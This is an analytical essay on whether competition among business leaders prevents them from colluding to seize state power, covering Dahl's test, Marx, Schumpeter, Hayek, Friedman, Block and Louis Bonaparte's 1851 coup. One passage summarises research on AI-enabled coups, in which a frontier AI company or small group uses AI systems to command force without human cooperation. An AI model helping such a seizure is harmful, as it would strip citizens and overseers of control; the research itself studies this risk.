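# Whether competition under capitalism prevents business leaders from jointly seizing state power

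## What the claim says and what would count as a seizure of power

Political theorists and sociologists have argued for more than a century about whether the people who own and run large companies can act together in politics, and what would happen to democracy if they did. *Enemy of the (democratic) state* (Katic and Mizruchi, 2025) traces this worry in the United States back to Thomas Jefferson and says it reached a height in the decades around 1900, when fear of a "Money Trust" under the heads of large corporate empires became a major political issue. A common reassurance is that capitalism itself guards against this danger, because business leaders who compete for customers, workers and capital would find it hard to conspire together.

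The strong form of the claim is that business leaders in a capitalist economy cannot collude to seize state power. The weak form is that competition only makes such collusion unlikely. Collusion here means an agreement, open or tacit, among rivals to act together for a shared gain. Writers on business and politics often fail to separate the two forms. In Katic and Mizruchi's summary, pluralists, who see power as spread among competing groups, hold that conflicts of interest between industries make joint action by business as a whole "extremely difficult, if not impossible". That phrase covers both the weak form and the strong one. The political scientist Grant McConnell came close to the strong form in 1966, when he judged American business "incapable of exercising political domination save in exceptional circumstances". The sociologist Domhoff (2007) quotes this line in *C. Wright Mills,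 Power Structure Research* in order to answer it. McConnell's exception leaves a lot of room for coups, which are exceptional circumstances more or less by definition.

One clear counterexample refutes the strong form of the claim. The leaders must come from separate companies, and they must have agreed with each other to seize power. Wanting the same thing is not enough, and neither is agreeing on ordinary politics. The plot need not have succeeded, since rivals who conspired but failed to win over the army still show that rivals can conspire. A coup arranged by one company for itself does not qualify, because it is no evidence about collusion among rivals and neither form of the claim rules it out. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use artificial intelligence (AI) to take power, describes such a case in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview.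 In the original "banana republic", an American fruit company arranged a military coup in a poor country because it suited the company's interests.

No single case can refute the weak form. To refute it, a critic would have to show how often business leaders joined in a seizure when they had a motive and an opportunity, and whether they did so more often where competition was weaker. Those rates are hard to estimate because nobody keeps a record of the coups that executives discussed and dropped. Even if the weak form has been true in every decade so far, it could stop being true if the number of companies that have to agree falls far enough.

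### Seizure, influence and election

Seizing state power means unlawfully taking or keeping control of a government, either by force or through an office-holder who removes the limits on the office. Most of what companies do in politics does not meet this definition, because it is lawful or does not involve control of the government.

Lobbying is ordinarily lawful and does not give companies control of the state. Domhoff describes it as particular companies and sectors pursuing narrow policy concerns by sending lobbyists, company lawyers and trade associations to congressional committees, government departments and regulators. Regulatory capture goes further, because an agency comes to serve the industry it should be policing. The industry gains favourable rules in its own field but does not control the rest of the government. A company that bribes a minister breaks the law, but it buys a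 decision rather than control of the state. A business owner who wins a fair election does control a government, but that control is lawful as long as courts can overrule the new office-holder and voters can remove them.

Lawful influence can still do harm. Katic and Mizruchi observe that private economic power can make a democracy less fair without ending it. But how much power business has is a separate question from whether its leaders can seize a state, so heavy lobbying does not prove that they can, and the absence of coups does not prove that business has little power.

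Davidson sorts coups proper into two main types, while granting that scholars divide them in other ways. In a military coup, people inside the armed forces, usually senior officers, order troops to occupy important buildings, intimidate anyone who might resist, and announce on the radio that they have won. The announcement is important because, in the account Davidson takes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, the plotters' central task is to make every unit expect the coup to succeed. Soldiers do not want to fight their own countrymen on the losing side, so they join whichever side seems to be winning. Davidson gives the example of a tenth of an army, which can prevail even if most of the rest prefers the old government, provided that those who prefer it do not know how many others do too.

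In an executive coup, or self-coup, a leader who already holds office packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to expand the leader's own powers, until no check is left. Davidson's fullest example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. This type of coup is hard to date because many of the steps are laws that a legislature passed by proper procedure, and the break with the old legal order may be visible only in looking back over all of them. Business leaders who back such a president early on may not know that they are backing a seizure of power, or may be able to deny it convincingly.

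Businesspeople can finance either type, by paying officers or funding newspapers that call for a coup, or by bankrolling a president who is removing the limits on the office. Joint financing counts as collusion in a seizure, since a person who knowingly pays for a coup takes part in it. But the financiers don't necessarily rule afterwards, because the general or president controls the troops and the office, while they have only a promise. It is different, and much rarer, for a company to take power in its own name. Davidson, who uses "corporate coup" for a seizure that a company stages, finds few precedents, and the ones he has in mind mostly involve rich American companies in very poor countries.

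### Dahl's test

Whether business leaders could jointly seize state power depends partly on what makes a group powerful, and most scholars take their answer to that question from the political scientist Robert Dahl. The sociologists Floyd Hunter and C. Wright Mills had each described a small, connected group of people who made the main decisions, Hunter in a 1953 study of Atlanta and Mills for the United States in *The Power Elite* (1956). Dahl replied in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958) that a group has power only if it has both a high level of resources and a high level of unity. For example, billionaires who want different things can cancel each other out, and a tenants' association may be united but have no money to pursue its goals.

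Katic and Mizruchi report that virtually everybody in the dispute accepted this test, which is understandable because it favours neither side. Elite theorists, who think with Mills that a small, connected group at the top makes the main decisions, can use it to argue that business rules if they can show that business is united, and pluralists can use it to argue the opposite. Most participants also agreed that large corporations had more resources than anyone else, though the economist John Kenneth Galbraith believed that the state and organised labour were strong enough to balance them. They disagreed enormously about business unity, meaning the degree to which large firms and their owners agree on political aims and act on them together.

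Scholars still disagree about how united corporate leaders are. In *Power without Efficacy*, Mizruchi (2007) argued that by the 2000s the American corporate elite was "unable (or unwilling) to act collectively" on the country's problems, even though its individual members were more powerful than at any time since the 1920s. In Dahl's terms, they had the resources but had lost their unity. Domhoff (2015), in *Is the Corporate Elite Fractured, or Is There Continuing Corporate Dominance?*, compares an account of that kind with a rival one in which corporate leaders remain united. Mizruchi's approach in *The Structure of Corporate Political Action* may be more useful. Since business shows both unity and conflict, he asks when each occurs. Unity also varies with what is at stake. Katic and Mizruchi cite a study in which social ties among firms helped produce joint support for the North American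 Free Trade Agreement, but campaigning together for a trade agreement is not evidence that companies would join in treason.

One reservation about the test comes from Mizruchi, who points out that the link between unity and power is less secure than it looks. Studies of military units do not clearly show that cohesive ones perform better, and some researchers think diverse groups do well even when their members quarrel. This objection seems weak for coups, where plotters need unity because a member who disagrees can go to the police. A second reservation is that the evidence is hard to get. Dahl wanted to see who won and lost on a range of specific decisions, and Domhoff replies that researchers can seldom reconstruct a decision without archives or later revelations by insiders. This is a serious problem for studying secret plots, since the best-kept ones would leave the fewest traces. But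 Dahl had a good answer, which is that if the visible leaders do not look like a ruling group, a believer can always suppose a hidden group behind them, and another behind that, so no finding could ever count against the theory. Documented cases are the only way to avoid this problem, even if the documents come late and some cases never surface.

### Why rivals may fail to act on a shared interest

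Companies can want the same thing and still not pursue it, usually because of a collective action problem, in which each company does better by leaving the cost to the others. Suppose a new law would be worth $10 million to each of twenty firms, and the campaign for it would cost $30 million. Together the firms would gain $200 million, but no single firm will pay for the campaign, because it would spend $30 million to get $10 million. If all twenty split the bill, each pays $1.5 million and comes out $8.5 million ahead. However, a firm that stays out while the other nineteen pay keeps the full $10 million, so the campaign doesn't happen if every firm reasons this way.

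The problem is smaller when there are fewer firms. If three firms owned the whole industry, with the same $200 million at stake, each would gain about $67 million from the law, so any one of them could pay the full $30 million alone and still be about $37 million better off.

Arguments about business and the state often cite economic concentration, the share of an economy's or industry's assets or sales held by its few largest firms. Researchers measure it in several ways. Among the studies that Katic and Mizruchi review, one by Jacobs used the share of all American manufacturing assets that the hundred largest firms controlled in each year from 1948 to 1978. Another, by Esty and Caves, used the four-firm concentration ratio for 35 industries. This ratio is the combined market share of the four biggest sellers, so if they have 30, 20, 10 and 5 percent, it is 65 percent. Concentration is easier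 to measure than unity, and the two tend to go together. But a high ratio means only that few people would have to agree, and they may not, since even two companies that hold a whole market between them can be bitter rivals.

### Four steps to a joint seizure

Dahl's test was about power in general, so it does not cover two things a coup requires. One is armed force, which money does not guarantee. The other is the desire to take over the state, which a group with ample resources and perfect unity may lack. A joint seizure by business leaders therefore has to get through four steps, and failure at any of them would stop it.

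Business leaders must first want to seize power, which means preferring the risks of an illegal takeover to whatever they can get through lawful influence. They must then agree in secret. The collective action problem is worst at this stage, because a leader who stays out of the plot avoids the risk of prison and may still benefit if it succeeds, and anyone the plotters approach could expose them.

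Next, the business leaders must command force. Davidson's interviewer asked him whether weapons manufacturers had ever used their own products to stage a coup, and he knew of no case. He explained that weapons need soldiers, who are trained by the military, not the manufacturers, and have a strong commitment to the rule of law. He added that a country buys from several suppliers, who "would need to all be colluding".

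Finally, the winners must divide power afterwards without turning on each other. Mizruchi argues that success can divide a group because it no longer has a shared aim. He was writing about lobbying and labour law, but the point also applies to coups, where those who lose a quarrel over power have no court to appeal to. Plotters who foresee such a quarrel have a reason not to join, which can prevent the initial agreement.

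A chain of steps like this is likely to fail even when no single step is very hard. If each step had a 50 percent chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole chain would succeed about 6 percent of the time. This supports the weak form of the claim but not the strong one. The claim is vulnerable to anything that removes a step or makes one nearly certain, because that would make success much more likely.

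Advanced AI is the main candidate for doing so. A frontier AI company is one that develops the most capable AI models of its time; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are current examples. Compute is the computing hardware and running time needed to train and operate those models, and its cost is one reason so few companies are at the frontier. Davidson thinks market forces could narrow the field to one, two or three companies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a very small group, or one person, could seize power by using AI systems to do work that once needed many willing people. Forethought's summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely plotters.

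The four main positions on whether business leaders could seize a state differ on these steps. Some people think competition keeps business leaders apart, because they expect rivals to be unable to reach or keep a secret agreement. Others think business has no need to seize the state, and that owners lack the wish to do so because governments already depend on private investment. A third group expects large owners to reach and keep such an agreement, because they know each other and share interests that outweigh their rivalries. A fourth group thinks advanced AI makes collusion unnecessary, because a single company or a small alliance could gain command of force through machines without having to win over soldiers or competitors.

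## The case that competition keeps business leaders apart

People who trust competition to stop business leaders from taking over a state point out that companies want different things from government. The usual example is a tariff on imported steel. If a tariff raises the price of steel from $800 to $1,000 a tonne, a steelmaker that sells five million tonnes a year gains $1 billion, while a carmaker that buys the same amount pays $1 billion more and has to absorb the cost or raise its prices. The two companies can set this dispute aside when they lobby together for something else, such as a cut in corporate tax. If they took over the government, they would have to settle it, because a government has to set some tariff, even if it is zero.

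Rivals also gain from each other's misfortunes. When a company fails, its competitors can take its customers, hire its skilled staff and buy its factories cheaply, so they have little reason to protect it from the state and may even want to help the state act against it. *Can Capitalism Save Democracy?* (Sinanoglu, Way and Levitsky, *Journal of Democracy*, 2025) describes several cases in which one business owner stood to gain from another's loss. As prime minister of Hungary, Viktor Orbán used taxes to try to push foreign-owned supermarkets out of the country, which would let his business allies expand their market share. When the media and construction magnate Lajos Simicska broke with Orbán, one of Orbán's childhood friends took over his privileged position.

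Anyone who joins a plot therefore learns what their rivals are planning, and by informing on them could get rid of competitors and earn the government's gratitude. Sinanoglu and colleagues give a sense of what that gratitude might be worth. US federal contracts totaled $759 billion in 2023, and in Turkey the head of a construction company who had openly backed President Erdoğan's 2017 constitutional referendum obtained a billion-dollar property deal in Istanbul. News of a coup would presumably be worth more to a government than an endorsement. This makes the collective action problem, which the economist Mancur Olson set out in 1965, worse than usual, because a plotter who defects would also be rewarded.

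If nobody informs on the plotters and the coup succeeds, one of them, or someone close to one of them, may end up governing the rest. Governments decide whose taxes to audit, who gets a licence, and which companies to bail out. Even an audit that finds nothing can hurt a company, because its share price falls during the investigation. Courts and elections limit these powers in a democracy, but they might not after a coup, and the new ruler could then seize the other plotters' factories.

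This fear of being ruled by a rival is probably the best reason to expect business leaders not to seize power together, because it also blocks the obvious way to settle their other disputes, which is to compensate the losers. Control of a whole state would give plotters enough to compensate whoever loses from a tariff, for example, but the losers would have to rely on a new ruler's promise, which no court could enforce.

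### Brothers in profit, enemies in loss

Karl Marx gave the best-known picture of rivalry among business owners, although he would not have found it reassuring. In *Capital Vol. III Part III* he imagines an economy in which owners have invested more capital than the available workers can make profitable. The owners have increased their total capital from 1,000 to 1,500, but their profit is still 100, so the rate of profit has fallen from 10 percent to 6⅔ percent. Some of the capital now has to lie idle or be ruined, and the owners have to settle whose capital that will be.

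Marx wrote that while business is good, competition produces an "operating fraternity of the capitalist class", in which each owner takes a share of the common loot in proportion to his investment. Once there are losses to share, he thought, each owner tries to push his portion onto someone else. Owners then settle who bears the losses by "strength and cunning", and competition becomes "a fight among hostile brothers".

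In *Capital Vol. III Part II*, Marx explains why capitalists are "brothers" as well as "hostile". In his account, owners move their capital from low-profit industries to high-profit ones until the rates roughly even out. Each owner's profit then depends on how much all owners together extract from all workers, not just on what he extracts from his own. Even an owner who employed no workers would have a stake in keeping labour cheap everywhere. Marx concludes that capitalists form a "veritable freemason society" against the working class, though there is "little love lost between them" as competitors. Most economists today reject the labour theory of value behind this reasoning, but a simpler version does not need it, since employers in almost any industry can gain from low wages and weak unions.

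So Marx only partly supports the view that competition keeps business leaders apart. He expected owners to unite against workers but fight each other over losses. He also wrote that in any market, the stronger side acts more or less as a united whole, while members of the weaker side each try to save themselves. If the same rule applied to a coup, a business plot would be fragile but possible, because the conspirators would stay loyal while they seemed to be winning and make separate deals with the government once they seemed to be losing.

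### Divided elites and a class that needs a master

Joseph Schumpeter made two separate arguments in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that bear on whether business leaders could rule. He argued that divisions among elites keep democracy alive, and that business owners make poor rulers.

The argument about divisions starts from Schumpeter's definition of democracy. He thought that the people only accept or refuse their rulers, rather than ruling in any obvious sense themselves, and that the mark of a democracy is "free competition among would-be leaders for the vote of the electorate". Katic and Mizruchi explain why this requires a divided elite. Because members of the elite have conflicting interests, some are always out of office, and they can ask an unhappy public to remove those who are in. If the elite all agreed, voters would have nobody to turn to.

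The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset developed the same idea in 1962, in his introduction to Robert Michels's *Political Parties*. Michels had claimed that every large organisation, and by extension society as a whole, must become an oligarchy. Lipset replied that political leaders have to respond to the public as long as organised groups compete for its votes. Katic and Mizruchi point out that this works only if the competing groups stand for substantially different policies. Two parties that agree on everything the rich care about would offer little protection from them.

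Katic and Mizruchi note that Schumpeter and Lipset both had political elites in mind, mainly elected officials. Schumpeter insisted that politics is a profession with interests of its own, which is why politicians so often fail to serve the class they come from. He quotes a successful politician's remark that businessmen do not understand that "exactly as they are dealing in oil so I am dealing in votes". Schumpeter's democracy therefore depends on competition between politicians, not between companies. A country could have fierce competition in every industry and only one party on the ballot. Katic and Mizruchi extend the argument to business and warn that if democracy depends on conflict within the elite, a united business community could endanger it. The argument does not establish that business will stay divided.

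Schumpeter also argued that the bourgeoisie, the class of industrialists, merchants and bankers, is politically helpless. A medieval lord could fight for his own interests in person, and people of every class were used to obeying him, but factory owners have no such aura. "The stock exchange is a poor substitute for the Holy Grail," Schumpeter wrote, and a genius in the office may be unable to "say boo to a goose" outside it. Business owners can promise money, threaten to withhold it, or hire a politician, a journalist or a mercenary captain, but he thought people greatly overrated the political value of these methods.

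Schumpeter's evidence was historical. In England the aristocracy went on running the state throughout the best years of capitalism, and most business owners liked this division of labour. The merchants who governed the Low Countries had to hand power to a warlord in practically every emergency. Schumpeter concluded that, without protection from a group outside business, the bourgeoisie cannot lead a nation or even look after its own interests, and so "needs a master". Piano (2018) reads him as saying that leading businesspeople are exceptional only in their capacity for work, not in their ability to lead in politics. Catephores, in *The Imperious Austrian*, notes how strikingly Schumpeter's judgement echoes Marx's remarks on bourgeois timidity.

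This second argument does not depend on competition, since on this argument a perfectly united business class would rule just as badly. The evidence is also selective. Schumpeter treats Venice and Genoa as products of exceptionally favourable conditions and explains the United States by unique circumstances that were already fading, so he sets aside several of the best counterexamples. More recent history counts against his view that business owners lack personal appeal. Silvio Berlusconi and Donald Trump both ran companies before winning elections and leading governments.

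If Schumpeter was right that business leaders need a master, those who wanted to overthrow a government would pay a general or a demagogue to do it rather than try to rule in its place. His argument makes direct rule by business leaders unlikely, but it gives no reason to think that they would refuse to finance someone else's coup together, which would still be collusion.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, has made a similar judgement about the owners of large technology companies. In *The battle between autocracy and democracy has blinded us*, a commentary for *Fortune*, Wallach (2022) wrote that "they show no collective interest or ability to rule directly", except for a general desire to keep their privileged position. His examples of their disagreements are the liberal ideals that led Jeff Bezos to buy *The Washington Post*, the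 conservatism of Peter Thiel, and the libertarianism that Elon Musk professed when he set out to buy Twitter.

Wallach's sentence describes a few people in June 2022, and he offers no theory of why it should stay true. His exception is also large, because business leaders share a desire to keep their privileged position, and that desire could become a motive for a coup if a government seriously threatened it. But he doesn't think they need a coup. In his account, social media fragments public debate so badly that nobody can build enough support to regulate the companies, and their owners share an interest in letting this continue. They can therefore disagree about politics and still keep their position.

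### Private ownership as a dispersal of power

Friedrich Hayek and Milton Friedman, economists who defended free markets, made a broader case that does not depend on business owners being timid or bad at politics. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek argued that nobody has complete power over us because many people, acting independently, control the means of production. A worker whose employer mistreats him can look for another employer, but if the state owns everything, there is no other employer. Hayek thought that even a very rich employer has less power over his neighbours than a minor official who can use the coercive power of the state.

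Friedman added in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that private wealth can check political power, as long as different people hold the two. Under capitalism, someone with unpopular opinions has to persuade only a few wealthy people to fund a campaign, and Friedman observed that radical movements had often relied on such patrons. One of his examples was Friedrich Engels, who supported Marx with money from his family's cotton mills. The same reasoning applies to a coup by business leaders. Even if many rich people joined it, some would be left out or would object, and they could pay for newspapers, lawyers and an opposition party.

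The most recent defence of this argument, by Sinanoglu and colleagues, offers much more evidence than earlier ones. They compare countries' political systems with data on state ownership from the Varieties of Democracy project and with the Heritage Foundation's Index of Economic Freedom. They find that almost all countries with state-dominated economies are authoritarian and almost all economically liberal countries are democratic. Outside the oil states, nearly every high-income country with a large and diverse private sector is a democracy.

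The strong correlation does not settle what causes what. Schumpeter wrote that modern democracy "rose along with capitalism and in causal connection with it" (quoted in Elliott 1994, *Joseph A. Schumpeter and the Theory of Democracy*). But the cause could also run the other way, since democratic governments may be more inclined to respect private property. Part of the correlation may also come from the Heritage Foundation's index, which includes scores for the courts and government integrity, where democracies tend to do well anyway. Katic and Mizruchi add that every known modern democracy has had a capitalist economy, but that many capitalist countries have not been democracies. This suggests that private ownership may be necessary for democracy but is not enough.

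The case histories are better evidence, because they show how private money sustains an opposition. African leaders in the 1960s and 1970s used licences, import quotas and control over bank loans to prevent independent business elites from emerging, and opposition parties without funds often had to join the government. Sinanoglu and colleagues report that this changed when African countries liberalised their financial systems in the 1990s. In Kenya, entrepreneurs helped Mwai Kibaki defeat the long-ruling party in 2002. Mexican businesses backed the opposition National Action Party for two decades before it won the presidency in 2000. In Ukraine in 2004, private companies paid for thousands of video cameras to record election fraud, and then for tents, heaters and food for the people protesting against it.

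In Russia, by contrast, the Kremlin had cut off the opposition's independent funding by the mid-2000s, well before repression reached its present level. In the 1999 election, independent television had raised the main opposition parties' combined vote by 6.3 percentage points among people exposed to it, according to a study that Sinanoglu and colleagues cite.

These histories cast doubt on the claim that business leaders are too divided to act together. The Ukrainian owners who financed the protests acted on a shared political aim. Sinanoglu and colleagues end their essay by calling on the business community to "act collectively" against regulatory overreach, which would be pointless advice if it couldn't. If business leaders can unite to rescue a democracy, it is hard to believe that they are too divided to threaten one.

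But the defenders can fairly reply that resisting a seizure takes far less unity than carrying one out. One rich patron can keep a newspaper open even if no other business leader helps. A secret plot can collapse if a single member talks. Business leaders can also support an opposition party openly without having to trust a competitor with control of the tax office.

Sinanoglu and colleagues acknowledge that big business supported dictators in Germany in the early 1930s and in Latin America during the Cold War. But they judge that capitalism has on balance done much more to strengthen democracy than to weaken it, and that governments taking control of business are a more direct threat than business taking control of governments. Because this is a judgement on balance, it can support only the weak form of the claim.

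### Shared threats and concentrated ownership

We can learn little from disagreements over tariffs about how business leaders would respond to a threat to all property. Suppose the steelmaker and the carmaker from the earlier example are each worth $20 billion. Their dispute over the tariff is about $1 billion a year. A government that planned to nationalise both companies without compensation would threaten $40 billion, and the two owners would be on the same side. Capitalists who disagree about everything else, like Marx's freemasons, might still agree that there should be capitalists. Business leaders would also be most tempted to consider a coup when facing a threat of this kind, so the evidence from ordinary lobbying comes from the wrong circumstances.

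Those who trust competition can answer that governments rarely threaten everyone at once. It is safer to attack one owner and leave the others alone, or offer them a share of what he loses. When Vladimir Putin prosecuted the oil magnate Mikhail Khodorkovsky, other Russian business leaders did almost nothing, although Sinanoglu and colleagues judge that the prosecution seriously threatened them too. This is good evidence that a shared threat does not automatically produce joint action, but weaker evidence that competition kept these leaders apart. Sinanoglu and colleagues blame the state's control of the courts, which left even the largest companies helpless, and people who fear the same ruler may keep quiet even if they are not rivals.

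The other serious difficulty is that Hayek's and Friedman's arguments depend on dispersed ownership. Suppose that each large owner has a 10 percent chance of being willing to finance resistance to a takeover, and that each decides independently. With a hundred owners, the chance that at least one will do so is more than 99.9 percent. With twenty it is 88 percent, and with three it is only 27 percent. Friedman's argument therefore gets weaker as ownership becomes more concentrated. It also gets weaker if owners influence each other, because their decisions are then not independent. Mizruchi's finding that the American corporate elite has fragmented supports the assumption of independence, but fragmentation does not increase the number of owners.

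Friedman thought that monopoly was less important to the American economy than people supposed, and that much of it depended on government help. Even an economy with a few dominant firms in each industry can contain many industries with opposed interests. Concentration can also make companies easier for a government to attack. Sinanoglu and colleagues note that American stock-market concentration is at its highest in decades, and argue that this leaves companies particularly vulnerable to antitrust cases. In a poll they cite, 83 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans supported stricter antitrust laws.

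Schumpeter went further and argued that concentration weakens business politically. When large companies replace thousands of small ones, property loses the owner-managers who used to defend it, along with their votes and local influence. Salaried executives tend to think like employees, and shareholders are too remote to care as an owner would. In his words, someone who holds a mere parcel of shares "loses the will to fight" for a factory. People who will not fight for their own property seem unlikely to risk prison for control of a state. But Schumpeter made an exception for corporations that a single person or family practically owns. Some of the largest technology companies at least partly fit this exception, including Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes.

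## The case that business has no need to seize the state

Schumpeter thought business owners were bad at ruling. Other writers, most of them on the left, argue that owners seldom need to rule because governments look after their interests anyway. Governments depend on private investment, these writers say, which gives business influence over them without any lobbying or plan. This influence is called structural power.

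The sociologist Fred Block set out this argument in his 1977 essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, which the socialist magazine Jacobin reprinted in 2020. He was arguing with other Marxists, many of whom still attributed government actions to the wishes of some group of capitalists. Some read Watergate as a fight between two wings of the capitalist class. Block thought they credited capitalists with far more foresight than capitalists had.

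### Business confidence

Block starts from a division of labour between capitalists and state managers, his term for the politicians and officials who run the government. Capitalists look after their own firms and lobby for contracts and tax relief, but they don't generally know what would keep capitalism as a whole going. State managers take on that problem because they lose their positions if political and economic order breaks down.

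State managers need a healthy economy whatever their own politics. A slump cuts tax revenue, makes it harder for the government to borrow, and turns the public against leaders who preside over unemployment and shortages. But under capitalism, private investors largely determine the level of economic activity. Before investing, a company considers labour costs and the size of the market, but also whether the country is stable, whether workers are under control, and whether taxes are likely to rise. Block calls the sum of these judgements across an economy "business confidence". Foreign bankers and currency speculators make similar judgements, which affect confidence at home. Investment falls when confidence does, so state managers avoid policies that would frighten investors.

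Suppose a government proposes to raise the tax on profits from 20 to 40 percent. A company is considering a $100 million factory that would earn $12 million a year before tax, but it could invest the money abroad and earn $8 million a year after tax. The factory would earn $9.6 million after tax at the old rate but only $7.2 million at the new one, so the company invests abroad. If fifty companies with similar plans make the same choice, and each factory would have employed 400 people, 20,000 jobs are not created, and builders and suppliers start laying off workers. The government also loses the $120 million a year it would have collected from those factories at the old rate. With unemployment rising and an election approaching, the finance minister withdraws the increase, and the companies build their factories.

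Nobody in this example conspired, or even had to think about politics beyond the tax rate. A deliberate investment strike would face a collective action problem, because each company would have to give up a profitable factory to put pressure on the government. Here the factory is no longer worth building, so a company that cares only about itself stays out. Competition limits the effect, because if the factory would still earn more than the alternatives, some rival will build it, however much business leaders dislike the tax. The mechanism protects the returns on new investment, but owners might want much more than that from a government.

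Block also described what happens when a left-wing government refuses to back down, drawing on several twentieth-century cases, including Chile under Salvador Allende. Speculators expect inflation and sell the currency. Companies raise prices to protect their profits from higher wages, money leaves the country, and foreign lenders hold back. The government responds with controls on prices, imports and foreign exchange, but these threaten individual owners directly, and domestic investment collapses. The government could take over private firms to put people back to work, but it promised its voters a gradual transition and has not prepared them for anything so drastic. In the end it loses its majority or an election, or the army removes it.

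Block insists that the army intervenes for its own reasons, not as a tool of business, and that conspiracies to destabilise such a government are "basically superfluous". If he is right, a coup that business leaders welcome is not evidence that they arranged it. But unnecessary conspiracies can still happen, and Block allows for some in his scenario. An owner about to lose a factory can't be sure the government will fall without help.

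### The market as a prison

The political scientist Charles Lindblom reached a similar conclusion without relying on Marxism. In *Politics and Markets* (1977) he wrote of the "privileged position of business", and he later compared the market to a prison. As Farrelly (2007) summarises his reasoning, a government cannot compel people to invest, hire more workers or cut their prices, so it has to induce them. Doubling the minimum wage, for example, might cause mass unemployment and capital flight. The punishment for an unwelcome policy follows from many separate business decisions, without anyone having to order it.

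Lindblom agreed that democracy has arisen only alongside markets, but his conclusion was less reassuring than Hayek's or Friedman's: the markets that democracy seems to need also restrict what voters can choose. A reviewer of his book in The New York Review of Books credited him with showing that the usual contrast between markets, which disperse power, and politics, which concentrates it, is partly true but "seriously exaggerated".

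Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* gives a recent example: Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a very large factory. This case differs somewhat from Block's example, because a single company that can choose where to build can bargain deliberately without any agreement with its rivals. It also gains from competition between governments that want the jobs.

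Long before Block and Lindblom, the German socialist Karl Kautsky wrote that the capitalist class "reigns but does not govern". He thought competition forced capitalists into an exhausting struggle in which the losers faced ruin. This left them no time for public affairs, so they left those to paid officials and were satisfied "to rule the government". In *The Social Revolution* he contrasted them with the aristocracy of Athens, which had the leisure to govern and to cultivate art and science. Kautsky thus agreed that competition keeps business owners out of government, but he attributed this to a lack of time rather than mutual distrust. His explanation is less convincing today, because a rich owner can hire managers, and Berlusconi and Trump both found time for politics. Block's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on capitalists being short of time.

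### What the absence of coups would mean

If Block and Lindblom are right, the rarity of business coups shows that business leaders are satisfied, not that they are unable to carry one out. They would fail at the first of the four steps to a joint seizure because they would not want to take the risk. Figures that Block quotes in an afterword to the 2020 reprint suggest why wealthy Americans might see little reason to risk prison to replace a system under which they do so well. The top tenth of households received 34.6 percent of income in 1980 and 50.5 percent in 2018.

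This makes the claim that competition prevents collusion harder to test. In ordinary times, business leaders would leave the government alone whether rivalry or satisfaction held them back, so peaceful decades can't be used to decide between the two explanations. The predictions differ when governments no longer have to fear a fall in investment. If rivalry holds business leaders back, they should remain divided even then, but if satisfaction does, some of them may start looking for other ways to protect themselves.

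Block's essay names three circumstances in which the investment threat fails. During a major war, the government controls the movement of money across borders, military orders keep factories busy, and a company that disrupted production in protest would look unpatriotic. In a depression, investment is already so low that threatening to cut it further has little effect, and the public demands action. Postwar reconstruction is similar. Block argues that the great expansions of government in the twentieth century came in these periods.

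Block's main example is Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal. Left-leaning leaders usually reassure investors by giving important posts to people with conventional financial experience, and he notes that even Nelson Mandela had to reassure business. In the depths of the Depression, Roosevelt could put his friend and neighbour Henry Morgenthau in charge of the Treasury and take the United States off the gold standard. This would normally have caused massive capital flight, but in 1933 investors still considered the United States safer than the alternatives. Roosevelt's government later passed the Social Security Act and a labour law that helped unions organise heavy industry, despite powerful business opposition.

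Block does not predict that business leaders will turn to coups at such times, and there are reasons to think that most would not. A government at war has a large army and often has public support, so business leaders may have more reason to attempt a coup but less chance of succeeding. In a depression, they can wait for the economy to recover, when Block expects the investment threat to return, and then campaign to undo the reforms. The danger is probably greatest when owners expect a loss to be permanent, as when the government nationalises their factories, because a recovery will not return them.

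Block wrote his afterword during the COVID-19 pandemic, which he thought might give a new Democratic administration an opportunity like Roosevelt's. The world economy was in a slump, investors still saw the United States as relatively safe, and governments had shown that they could print money to meet an emergency. Pressure from social movements might produce a radical Green New Deal, a programme to make the economy sustainable and more equal. If Joe Biden won but kept to centrist policies, Block warned, the Republicans would probably regain the presidency in 2024 with a more skilful and ruthless authoritarian than Donald Trump. The Republicans did win in 2024, though with Trump himself, and Congress did not pass a Green New Deal. Block claimed only that such a programme was possible, so these events do not refute him, but they show that his theory is of little help in predicting whether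 a government will use such an opportunity.

### Giving up the crown to save the purse

In *The Eighteenth Brumaire of Louis Bonaparte* (1852), Karl Marx described business owners who gave up political power because they thought doing so would protect their property. He was writing about the coup of December 1851, in which France's elected president, a nephew of Napoleon, overthrew parliament. The largest group in parliament, the party of Order, was an alliance of two royalist factions, the Legitimists, whom Marx identified with large landed property, and the Orleanists, whom he identified with finance and industry. After the left won by-elections in Paris in March 1850, the party passed a law that removed at least three million of the country's ten million voters from the rolls.

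The constitution barred Bonaparte from a second term. In July 1851, deputies voted 446 to 278 in favour of revising it, short of the required three-quarters majority. By then many business owners had lost patience with parliament. Trade had slumped, and they blamed the quarrel between the deputies and the president, although Marx pointed out that England was suffering a commercial crisis too. Voters in industrial districts publicly rebuked deputies who had opposed Bonaparte. On 25 November, manufacturers gathered to receive prize medals applauded as he promised them tranquillity. Four days later *The Economist* declared that every stock exchange in Europe recognised him as "the guardian of order". On 2 December his troops occupied the parliament building, and parliamentary leaders were dragged from their beds to prison.

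Marx thought the bourgeoisie had come to see its own parliament as a threat. Parliament depended on open debate, and its members could hardly argue about everything in public while expecting workers and peasants to keep quiet. In his account, the bourgeoisie therefore concluded that "in order to save its purse it must forfeit the crown", but it had no control over the government it got in return. On 4 December, Marx reports, drunken soldiers shot prosperous Parisians at their windows and bombarded the house of a man who had been among the loudest to applaud Bonaparte's speech.

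Marx shows that business leaders welcomed the coup but does not show that they planned it, so these events do not amount to a joint seizure of power by them. By his account, Bonaparte took 25 million francs from the Bank of France and used bribes to win over a general and the troops. The landed and financial factions of owners could share power in a parliament, but each wanted a different king, and the party of Order broke apart when they tried to combine their claims. Their rivalry made it harder for them to rule together, which helped Bonaparte replace the republic with his own rule.

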